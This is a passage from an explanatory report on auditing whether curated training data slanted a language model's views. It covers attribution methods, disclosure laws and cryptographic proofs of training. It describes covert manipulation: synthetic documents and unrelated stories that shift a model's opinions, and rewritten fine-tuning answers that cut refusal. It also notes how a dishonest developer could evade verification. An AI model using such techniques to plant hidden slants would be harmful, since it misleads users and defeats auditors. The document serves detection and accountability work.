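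Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2, two older and much smaller models, after fine-tuning them on sets of 5,000 examples. WARP's average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Adding up the results of membership tests gave errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points respectively, and guessing equal shares gave 15.4. One of the four datasets used the star ratings of Yelp reviews as its categories, which is close to estimating a mixture of opinions. On that dataset, WARP's error was about 2 points for BERT and 13 for GPT-2. Membership tests did better for GPT-2, with an error of 9 points. The researchers left open whether WARP would work on large language models.

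Both methods require the model's initial weights. For a model pretrained from scratch, these are random numbers that the developer seldom publishes. *SeedPrints* describes a way to tell which random seed a model's training started from, but matching a model to a known seed is much easier than reconstructing unknown initial weights. The auditor also can't substitute another set of random weights. The units inside a network have no fixed order, so the auditor's units would not line up with the finished model's, and the difference between the two sets of weights would be mostly noise.

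Even the correct starting weights would probably not help much. A random model's first training step on any English essay mainly teaches it which words are common, so essays for and against rent control would push its weights in nearly the same direction. The differences that matter to the auditor appear only after the model has learned the basics of the language, and a straight line from the random weights to the final ones is unlikely to follow the path that training took.

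The methods make more sense when the curation happened in midtraining and the developer has released the model from just before it, or when a company continued pretraining someone else's published base model. The auditor then has a meaningful starting point to compare the final model against, and a smaller change to explain.

### Slants too small to see in the mixture

Estimates from a model's output become less accurate as the categories get finer. With six broad domains, Luo and colleagues' method assigned 79% to 95% of the mixture to the right category. The figure was 62% to 66% with 17 parts of the Pile, and 30% with 87 programming languages. When they tried to separate C4 from other Common Crawl text, the figure for OLMo 1B fell from 94% to 20%.

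A curated slant can be much smaller than any of these categories. The synthetic documents that changed the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models made up about 1% of the training text, and a classifier would have sorted them by genre into news, research papers and so on. A share that small is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on corpora in which toxic text had replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens, and gave the classifier a separate category for it. The estimates of 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7% rose with the true share, but each was 2 to 3 points too high, so a 1% addition would be smaller than the error. Toxic language is also easier to recognise than a slant such as a position on housing policy.

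In the upsampling example at the start, repeating critical texts raised rent control's share of the corpus from 0.01% to 0.022%. Even with a perfect classifier, an auditor would need about 175,000 random passages from each of two models to detect that difference reliably. A classifier that wrongly flagged one passage in a thousand would produce about ten false matches for every real one in the uncurated model. But among text about rent control, the share that was critical rose from 30% to 68%. If the models' writing on the subject reflected those shares, about 25 passages from each would be enough to detect the change. An auditor who already suspects a topic should therefore prompt for it directly and measure the stance of the continuations.

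A developer can change which pages represent a domain without changing the domain's share of the corpus. C4's makers removed pages containing words on a forbidden list, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that pages mentioning certain identities, such as "gay" or "lesbian", were more likely to be removed. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research showing that GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from wealthier, urban and larger schools. In both cases, the remaining text was still web text. A developer could likewise replace tenants' websites with landlords' websites, and an estimate of each domain's share would stay the same.

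The subject of a text may not reveal which views it affects. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that models' views of a particular group shifted after fine-tuning on synthetic stories or code that never mentioned that group, using at most 3,700 stories at a time. An auditor with a perfect estimate of the mixture would have correctly recorded the text as fiction or code and had no reason to look at it again.

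## Tracing a view back to training documents

An auditor who knew exactly what a corpus contained would still not know which documents gave the model its view of rent control. Data attribution tries to determine how the model's output would differ if the developer had trained it without certain documents. The most direct method is to retrain the model without them and compare the outputs. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs cost $35,000, so leaving out 400 essays one at a time would cost $14 million, for a model much smaller than most commercial ones. Each essay would also need more than one run, because two runs on the same data differ by chance.

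### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the result of this experiment from the finished model. The auditor first chooses a query, a text whose probability needs explaining, such as "Rent control does more harm than good". Every document or query z has a gradient, g(z), which lists how fast the model's loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly. With n training documents and weights θ, the derivation in Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, goes roughly like this:

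1. Training has minimised the average loss, so the gradients of all the documents average to zero.
2. Giving one document, d, a little extra weight ε moves the minimum. At the new minimum, the average gradient plus ε · g(d) equals zero.
3. If the weights move by a small amount Δθ, the average gradient changes by H · Δθ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Therefore Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ · g(d).
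4. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/n, which moves the weights by (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g(d).
5. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss:

influence of d on q = (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(d)

A positive value means that removing the document would raise the loss on the query, so the document had made the statement more probable.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training documents. The query's gradient is (2, 1), essay A's is (2, 0) and essay B's is (0, 1). The dot product with the query's gradient is 4 for A and 1 for B. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, because the rest of the corpus constrains the first weight more. Dividing each essay's dot product by the entry for the weight it affects gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. Removing B would raise the query's loss by about 0.002,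 twice as much as removing A.

A high influence score may mean only that a document taught the model to write about housing. To isolate the view, the auditor can calculate the document's influence on "more harm than good" and subtract its influence on "more good than harm". Sindlinger and colleagues make this kind of comparison between a right and a wrong answer.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large neural networks. It also treats removing one document as a small change. Removing thousands of related documents is a large change, so adding up their separate scores may not give the effect of removing them together.

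### The cost on a large model

Each gradient of a model with 7 billion weights contains 7 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, and a million take up 14 petabytes. Researchers therefore compress each gradient into thousands of random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. With 16,000 numbers per gradient, a million gradients fit into 32 gigabytes.

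The full Hessian of such a model would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. GradSim, the simplest method, compares the gradients directly without using the Hessian. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients and reduces the weight of directions that would otherwise dominate every score. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, as the product of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million.

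Compression doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the gradients. Each gradient requires about as much computation as training on the document once, so scoring an entire corpus requires roughly as much as another pass of pretraining. In practice, researchers score a sample of the documents.

Trajectory methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't assume that it ended at a minimum. They need the order of the data and many checkpoints. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model with these averages takes up 84 gigabytes, and a thousand take up 84 terabytes.

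### How often the top documents are the right ones

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked text contains what a model learned from it. They trained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained each again without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names that expresses a fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had apparently made the difference there. They then scored about 5 million sentences with three methods and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The table shows the best results for the models trained on the most text.

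| What the model had learned | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" is possible, "There are all cars" is not | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", rather than "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

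K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout. The researchers also tried BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model. It was perfect at finding sentences with "himself" and "herself" and matched the best attribution method on word order in questions, but did worse on the rest.

Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the answer without containing it. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Such sentences may help a model guess the answer. Removing the sentences that supported a fact, along with many that mentioned just one of the names, only lowered accuracy on the facts covered in Wikipedia from 20.5% to 17.3%. A top-ranked document in an audit may therefore mention rent control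 without taking a position on it.

These models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. They cite a similar problem in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, where documents that supported a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the causes of such failures. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught a fact, the attribution method TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught it, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% in the same comparison. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's result to almost zero.

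One cause was averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carried the fact, and the rest drowned them out. Another was the usual training loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. If p is the probability of the correct token,

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p))

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only 1% of what it would with log-odds, even if that token states the fact. Using log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

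This fix may not work for views, because the invented facts had one-token answers, while an argument against rent control may run through a whole essay. The effect of repetition is more worrying, because a developer who adds thousands of reworded texts on one side of an issue creates the conditions in which the standard methods failed.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out a separate problem with trajectory methods: existing versions assume plain gradient descent, although developers almost always use AdamW. They compared estimated influences with the results of rerunning training without a document. For GPT-2 with continued pretraining on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation was 0.37–0.48, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Accounting for AdamW raised it to 0.73–0.84. For a fine-tuned Llama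 model with 1 billion parameters, the correction raised the correlation from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the model saw the document. Pretraining from scratch usually combines a high learning rate with a very long run, so these methods are likely to be least accurate for documents from early in pretraining. They should be more accurate for text the developer added near the end of midtraining.

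### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

An attribution score predicts what would happen if the developer changed a document's weight, and researchers can check it by changing the weight and retraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this during fine-tuning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen a behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted these examples, counted them twice or rewrote their answers, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

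The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Higher scores mean a safer model. With its original data, the model scored 84.1%.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples ranked as most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Counted twice | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 85.9% | 84.4% |
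| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

The scores did not predict the effect of reweighting. Deleting the selected examples did not lower refusal more than deleting random ones, and counting them twice did not raise it. Rewriting them to discourage refusal had a far larger effect than deleting them or counting them twice, and a larger effect than rewriting random examples. The researchers found the same pattern in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters when the behaviour was declining to answer unanswerable questions.

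Influence scores describe the effects of filtering and upsampling, which change how much a document counts. They don't directly describe the effect of rewriting it, as Musk proposed to do with Grok's corpus. Even if deleting certain documents changed little, they could still be important, because they might have been a good place to insert a different message. It is unclear whether this holds for pretraining, where a rewritten document is one of billions.

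### Why views are harder to trace than facts

A model usually picks up a view from thousands of documents, though it may learn a fact from only a handful. Suppose 10,000 articles each raise a model's opposition to rent control by 0.002 percentage points. If their effects added up, together they would produce a 20-point slant, but each article's effect would be far smaller than the chance difference between two training runs. Ranking the articles by influence would still put one of them first, and an auditor could easily mistake it for the cause.

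In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove several such tendencies from OLMo 3. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from its developer's open post-training data. They then ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour, using EK-FAC, two methods based on activations and a language model judge. Removing the top 10% and retraining worked better than removing a random 10% for refusal, but generally not for a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue or most other behaviours. Removing 25% gave similar results.

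The same methods had worked when the cause was concentrated. In one test, training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones made 19% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the half of the data that the judge ranked highest reduced this to zero. EK-FAC, which took the most computing time of the methods, reduced it only to 12%, compared with 14% for random removal.

Rosser and Lee suggest that almost every example may contribute a little to the behaviour, or that the model may have picked it up before fine-tuning, which only brings it out. Both explanations fit the finding that fine-tuning on only coding problems also produced the liberal lean. If the second explanation is right, an auditor who searches the post-training data is looking at the wrong stage. But as with the "pre-train locked" values, a slant's resistance to removal is only weak evidence that it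 came from pretraining. The experiment also used only about 1% of the post-training data and updated only a small set of added weights.

In another attempt, researchers used the same open data to explain how OLMo 3's values changed during post-training. They ranked 265 values, such as luxury and trauma responsiveness, after each stage, using nearly 44,000 queries that each set two values against each other. The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, and little during reinforcement learning. They then compared the average direction in which a dataset pushed the model's activations with a direction for each value. This comparison predicted the changes better than chance, but much of what it captured was a general shift towards or away from refusing. A random-looking 1% of a dataset predicted the changes about as well as all of it, which suggests the values were spread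 thinly throughout the dataset.

That work also showed that a ranking can leave a change in behaviour unexplained. After DPO, OLMo 3 had begun to validate the delusions of users with psychosis. The preferred response complied with the user in the highest-scoring training example and refused in the lowest-scoring one, but the scores didn't explain why the first kind of example had more effect on the model.

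The evidence from pretraining is also discouraging. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity much more, by a factor of four to ten, when they suppressed individual tokens, about 2% of the total. That method may not work as well for an opinion on housing policy, which isn't concentrated in a few words the way insults are.

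Filtering poses a different problem, because attribution ranks only documents in the corpus. If the developer had removed every essay in favour of rent control, the method would rank the remaining critical essays highly, and an auditor might suspect upsampling. The auditor could also estimate the effect of adding a missing essay by setting ε to +1/n instead of −1/n, since the formula works for any text. But a strong score would show only that the essay would have changed the model's view, not that the developer had removed it. An essay written after the corpus was collected could get the same score.

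### Working with a surrogate corpus

Outside auditors lack the real corpus and often the model's weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well attribution works without access to the target model. They trained proxy models on the target's data, calculated attribution scores on the proxies, and used the scores to predict the outputs of 50 copies of the target, each retrained on a random part of the data. When the target was GPT-2, predictions from an identical proxy had a correlation of 0.169 with the actual outputs. A proxy two-thirds the size reached 0.165, and one with 3% of the parameters reached 0.104. In a test with image models, a deeper version of the target's design reached 0.28, but a model of similar size with a different design reached only 0.10. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs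 made little difference.

A chatbot's architecture is fairly easy to guess, since nearly all chatbots are transformers. But the researchers trained every proxy in the study on the target model's actual training data. They left out the case where that data is missing, which they say violates the definition of the task.

Another of their results shows that a high attribution score is not evidence that a model was trained on a document. GPT-2's attribution scores for a set of Wikipedia articles were slightly better before it was fine-tuned on them (a correlation of 0.182) than after (0.161), so a model can assign meaningful influence to text it was never trained on.

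An auditor with open weights can still use a surrogate corpus to form hypotheses. The auditor would collect documents on housing from public datasets, score each by its influence on the two opposed statements, and read the highest-scoring ones. If most were columns that describe rent control as a price ceiling, such columns would be a candidate cause of the slant. The auditor could then continue training the base model on more of them, and separately on matched columns without the phrase, and compare how much the slant grows. That experiment tests what the columns can do to the model, but like the text SELECT chooses, they may have the same effect as the real training text without resembling it.

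*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) uses OLMo's open corpus in place of other models' undisclosed data and searches it for documents that activate features linked to broad misbehaviour. The paper concludes only that the method identifies "the kind of content that may have shaped the features". The researchers could not afford the direct test, which would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining.

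*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion from similar evidence. The researchers studied 125 edits that volunteers had made to Wikipedia to add information on animal welfare. Using TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked 36 of the added sections against 36 other sections from the same articles. The volunteers' sections took 68% of the top five places for questions on animal welfare, compared with 52% for general questions about the same companies and people. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the volunteers' text and random Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions came from the volunteers.

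Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle animal welfare. But half of the 72 sections were about animal welfare and half were not, so any text on animal welfare might have ranked as high. They acknowledge that they did not compare the edits with animal welfare text by other people. The results also don't show that Meta's copy of Wikipedia included the edits, and they measured influence on how well the model predicts text, not on what it says in conversation.

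That distinction may change which documents look important. The most influential edits in their study were concrete and included dates, such as a supermarket's pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens by a certain year. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) tested behaviour instead and found that text asserting a moral view shifted a model's reasoning about animals more than concrete description did. An auditor who ranked articles only by their effect on the model's predictions might pick out detailed reports on rent levels and miss the opinion pieces that changed its judgements.

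The choice of method can also introduce error or bias. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try methods until one supports the claim they want to make. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the methods before seeing any scores and reporting all the results, including those from a plain keyword search.

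Matlin and colleagues argue that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation. Developers could use a ranking to find a property that makes text useful, then select new text with that property. In their view, five claims each need separate evidence: that certain data contributed, that a particular property explains the contribution, that the explanation predicts new cases, that changing the data changes the model, and that a known mechanism inside the model connects the two. For instance, even if adding price-ceiling columns increases the slant, the cause could be their confident tone rather than the phrase.

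Their paper reports no new experiments, and they accept that the argument fails if cheaper ways of selecting data work as well for the same total cost. The same test applies to auditors, who could often get a list of suspect documents much more cheaply from a keyword search or a language model.

### What access to the real corpus adds

A developer, or an auditor with contractual or legal access to the data, can examine the documents that the model actually learned from. They can measure upsampling directly by counting the copies of each essay, including reworded ones. They can calculate influence scores separately for the web crawl, the midtraining data and the post-training data. They can also check what the filters discarded. If a classifier rejected 60% of the essays for rent control and 10% of equally well-written essays against it, the filter favours one side, regardless of the influence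 scores.

The auditor can then test the suspected cause by retraining the model without a group of documents, such as all the synthetic text on housing. Removing a single document would rarely have a measurable effect. Replacing the group with neutral text on the same subject keeps the amount of training equal and avoids leaving the model ignorant of housing. Because results vary by chance, the auditor needs several runs with the group and several without. Three of each would cost about $210,000 at the price of Tice and colleagues' runs. Even a study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

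If the group entered in midtraining, the developer can restart from the checkpoint just before it, using a fraction of the compute of a full run. The developer should then follow the original recipe for the rest of training, including post-training, so that the comparison applies to the assistant people use. If the original assistant opposed rent control in 65 answers out of 100 and the retrained ones averaged 53, the documents would account for about 12 points of the slant. An outsider who found the same documents in a public corpus could not run this comparison, because it also requires the developer's checkpoint, data order and post-training data.

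## Checking records of the corpus

A developer's own records contain much of what outsiders try to infer about a corpus, including which pages the developer collected, which it discarded and in what order it trained on the rest. These records help an auditor only if they cover the decisions that could create a slant and the auditor can confirm that they describe the model on sale.

### What the record has to include

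Suppose three developers each publish a complete list of their training documents. Every list contains the same 700 articles on rent control, 200 in favour and 500 against.

| Developer | Collected (for / against) | Filter | Kept (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 / 500 | Classifier trained to recognise support for rent control | 200 / 500 |
| B | 200 / 500 | None | 200 / 500 |
| C | 500 / 500 | Rule that rejects pages with many typing errors | 200 / 500 |

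The three final corpora are identical, so analyzing them can't identify developer A. To tell B from the other two, the auditor also needs the pool, meaning everything the developer collected before filtering. To tell A from C, the auditor needs the filter's code, the examples used to train it and the score at which it discards a page. Even then, C may have chosen its rule knowing whose pages it would remove, and only emails or design documents could show whether it did.

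A pool can be slanted too. B may have few supportive articles because its crawler never visited tenants' websites, so the record should start with the crawler's lists of starting and blocked sites.

For rewritten text, the auditor needs the original pages, the name of the model that rewrote them and the prompts used. One line in a prompt, such as an instruction to mention housing supply, could slant a million articles without changing their number or subjects. The auditor also needs the mixture weights, because a list that names each document once doesn't show whether the developer trained on the critical articles once or five times. The record should include the training order too, since Tice and colleagues found that the same kind of text had different effects early and late in training.

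### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

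The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. It requires developers to name large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped internet domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers may describe private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are publicly known.

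The Commission deliberately left out most of what an auditor of curation would want. In its notice, it treats "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential. Developers don't have to report the exact mix of sources, and they give the amount of text by choosing one of three very broad ranges. The questions on data processing concern copyright and illegal content, so developer A could complete the form without mentioning its classifier.

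Another gap in the list of domains is that it covers only sites whose content the developer used. If a filter discarded everything from a tenants' union, the union's site would be missing, but it would also be missing if the crawler had never visited it. A newspaper would still be listed if the filter discarded only its editorials supporting rent control.

Some of the required information could still help an auditor. Developers must identify the AI models that produced their synthetic text, which could alert the auditor to a slant borrowed from another company's chatbot. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The think tank with 400 essays could then get a direct answer instead of relying on membership inference, if the developer chose to reply. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rule,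 can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer, although many of the large companies had released updated models. The Commission had not explained how to assess a summary, so they wrote 242 criteria, of which only 17 concern data processing. SpaceXAI published its summary for Grok 4.5 in August, and the phrase "quality and safety" in it would fit either developer A's filter or developer C's.

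California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems available to Californians. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop them. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of the contents, including the data's sources, its collection dates and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Unlike the EU form, the summary must also include whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why.

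A sentence about removing low-quality text would probably answer that question. But developer A would have to disclose the classifier's purpose, omit it or misstate it. If evidence of the classifier emerged later, a regulator could compare that evidence with the published statement.

The table compares the two laws with the record described above.

| Part of the record | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
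|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and top domains; private data in general terms | High-level summary of sources or owners |
| Pool before filtering | Not required | Not required |
| Filter code and thresholds | Not required; describes handling of copyright and illegal content | Not required; states whether the developer modified the data, and why |
| Rewriting prompts | Not required; identifies the models that generated synthetic text | Not required; states whether the developer used synthetic data |
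| Mixture weights | Not required; gives size in very broad ranges | Not required; gives size in general ranges |
| Training order | Not required | Not required |

xAI sued to block the California law in late 2025, arguing that it violated the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The company had argued that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation, but, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* recounts, the court found the claim too abstract. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief it filed there in July, which argues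 that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems.

### US federal action on ideological bias

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the second, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slanted model would therefore violate this principle only if its developer intended the slant.

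The evidence that agencies have to collect reveals little about how vendors chose their pretraining data. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. An agency that wants more may ask about pretraining and post-training actions that affect factual accuracy, and about the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The memo does not ask for discarded pages or filter code, and it advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

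Agencies may also ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The answers could reveal filtering done for Chinese regulators. But the question would not cover curation a vendor did to make its model match the federal government's own idea of neutrality.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Resellers pose a further problem, because what they can tell an agency depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

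The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has drafted a contract clause on the same principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June draft requires them to ensure it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the duty covers how developers build a model as well as how they monitor it. A contractor who had never seen the corpus would therefore be guaranteeing how someone else had assembled it. EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners object that the clause refers to "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how to measure either.

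The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a broader approach in July 2026. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply to companies that market AI systems, whether or not they sell to the government. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) said that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological aims. The comment period closed on July 31.

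*FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the proposal targets deliberate design choices and does not treat inaccurate answers alone as violations. One of its examples is "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions", which would cover a secret viewpoint filter. The FTC would count steering regardless of the developer's motive, even if it was done to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. A clear and prominent disclosure could protect the company, but boilerplate probably would not.

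The proposal sets no technical test. A case about curation would presumably need evidence that the model's answers differed from what users reasonably expected, that the company caused this on purpose, and that it didn't tell users. Comparisons between models could support the first point. To investigate the second, the FTC can demand internal documents, which an outside auditor cannot do.

Even with those documents, the agency would need a standard for what counts as an undistorted answer. In its comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that training involves human choices throughout and has no "purely factual, objectively truthful stage". It says the FTC treats a model like a measuring instrument whose calibration someone can check. This objection is strongest for contested questions, such as whether rent control is good policy, and weaker where a company's own documents describe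 an aim it concealed from users.

### Tying the record to the model

An auditor who obtains a record still has to check that the developer didn't write it afterwards. A cryptographic hash helps with part of this. It turns a file of any length into a short string, such as 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the developer publishes the hash of its pool before filtering, it can't later swap in another pool without the auditor noticing.

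Developers can also arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. With 10 billion documents, a developer could prove that a particular page is in the collection by supplying 34 hashes, about one kilobyte, without revealing any other page. If the tree is sorted, the developer can also prove that an exact page is missing by showing the two entries it would fall between. But a copy with one changed comma would have a different hash, so this proof doesn't rule out close copies.

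Hashing takes little compute. At one gigabyte per second, a single computer could hash 10 trillion tokens of text, about 40 terabytes, in half a day. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The developer could have hashed one corpus and trained the model on another.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In outline, a proof of training data works like this:

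1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the code and a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and publishes a hash of each.
3. After training, it gives the record and the checkpoints to a verifier under confidentiality.
4. The verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints at random, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.
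5. For other stretches, the verifier checks that the model predicts the listed documents better just after training on them than just before.

The fifth step relies on models briefly overfitting to what they have just seen. The effect soon fades, but a verifier with checkpoints can measure it at its peak, when the signal is much stronger than in the finished model. The check applies only to listed documents, so it can reveal that the developer did not use a text it claims to have used, but finding secretly added text depends mainly on repeating the training.

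Repeating parts of the training takes computing power in proportion to the amount repeated. Suppose the record divides training into 1,000 stretches and 10 of them are recorded falsely. Repeating 50 at random takes about 5% of the original run's computing power and has a 40% chance of including at least one false stretch. If only one is false, the chance is 5%. The verifier should always repeat the last stretches, where even a little text can have a large effect. Processors round numbers slightly differently, so repeating an honestly recorded stretch won't match the record exactly, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a small change within the allowed error. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

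A proof of this kind confirms the final corpus, which is still the same for developers A, B and C. The verifier would also have to check the filtering by running the committed filter on pages from the committed pool and comparing the results with the final corpus. A random sample of 10,000 pages would probably reveal an undeclared filter that removed 1% of everything, but would almost certainly miss one that removed 300 articles on rent control from a pool of billions. An auditor who suspects that pages on a particular subject were removed should check every page on that subject in the pool.

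With attested hardware, a checker can trust a chip maker instead of repeating most of the training. The maker puts a secret key inside each processor. As the processor trains the model, it records hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights, then signs them with its key. Anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature. Training runs at close to normal speed, so this method suits large models better than repeating the training does. But a large run involves thousands of processors whose signed records have to be consistent with one another, and the developer physically possesses them all. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some protected server processors by tampering with the hardware.

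Zero-knowledge proofs require no trust in the hardware and reveal neither the data nor the weights. The developer produces a mathematical proof that running an agreed training program on data with one hash produces weights with another hash. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it takes a great deal of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and 16 images per step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. If the time per parameter stayed the same, proving a single step for a 7-billion-parameter language model would take about a week. Newer systems would need to be many thousands of times faster to prove a full pretraining run.

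### Testing the training order

An auditor can also test a claimed record against the finished model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to determine whether one company had secretly built its model from another's. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, they used the fact that models memorize text from late in training better than earlier text.

The tester takes a random sample of documents from the original training run and notes each one's position t(i) in the training order. The tester then measures how well the suspect model predicts each document, compared with an unrelated reference model, and calculates the rank correlation

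ρ( log p(suspect) − log p(reference), t )

If the original developer shuffled its data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that run, the expected correlation is zero, whatever the documents contain. In a large sample, even a tiny correlation is therefore strong evidence of a connection. With 100,000 documents, a correlation of 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

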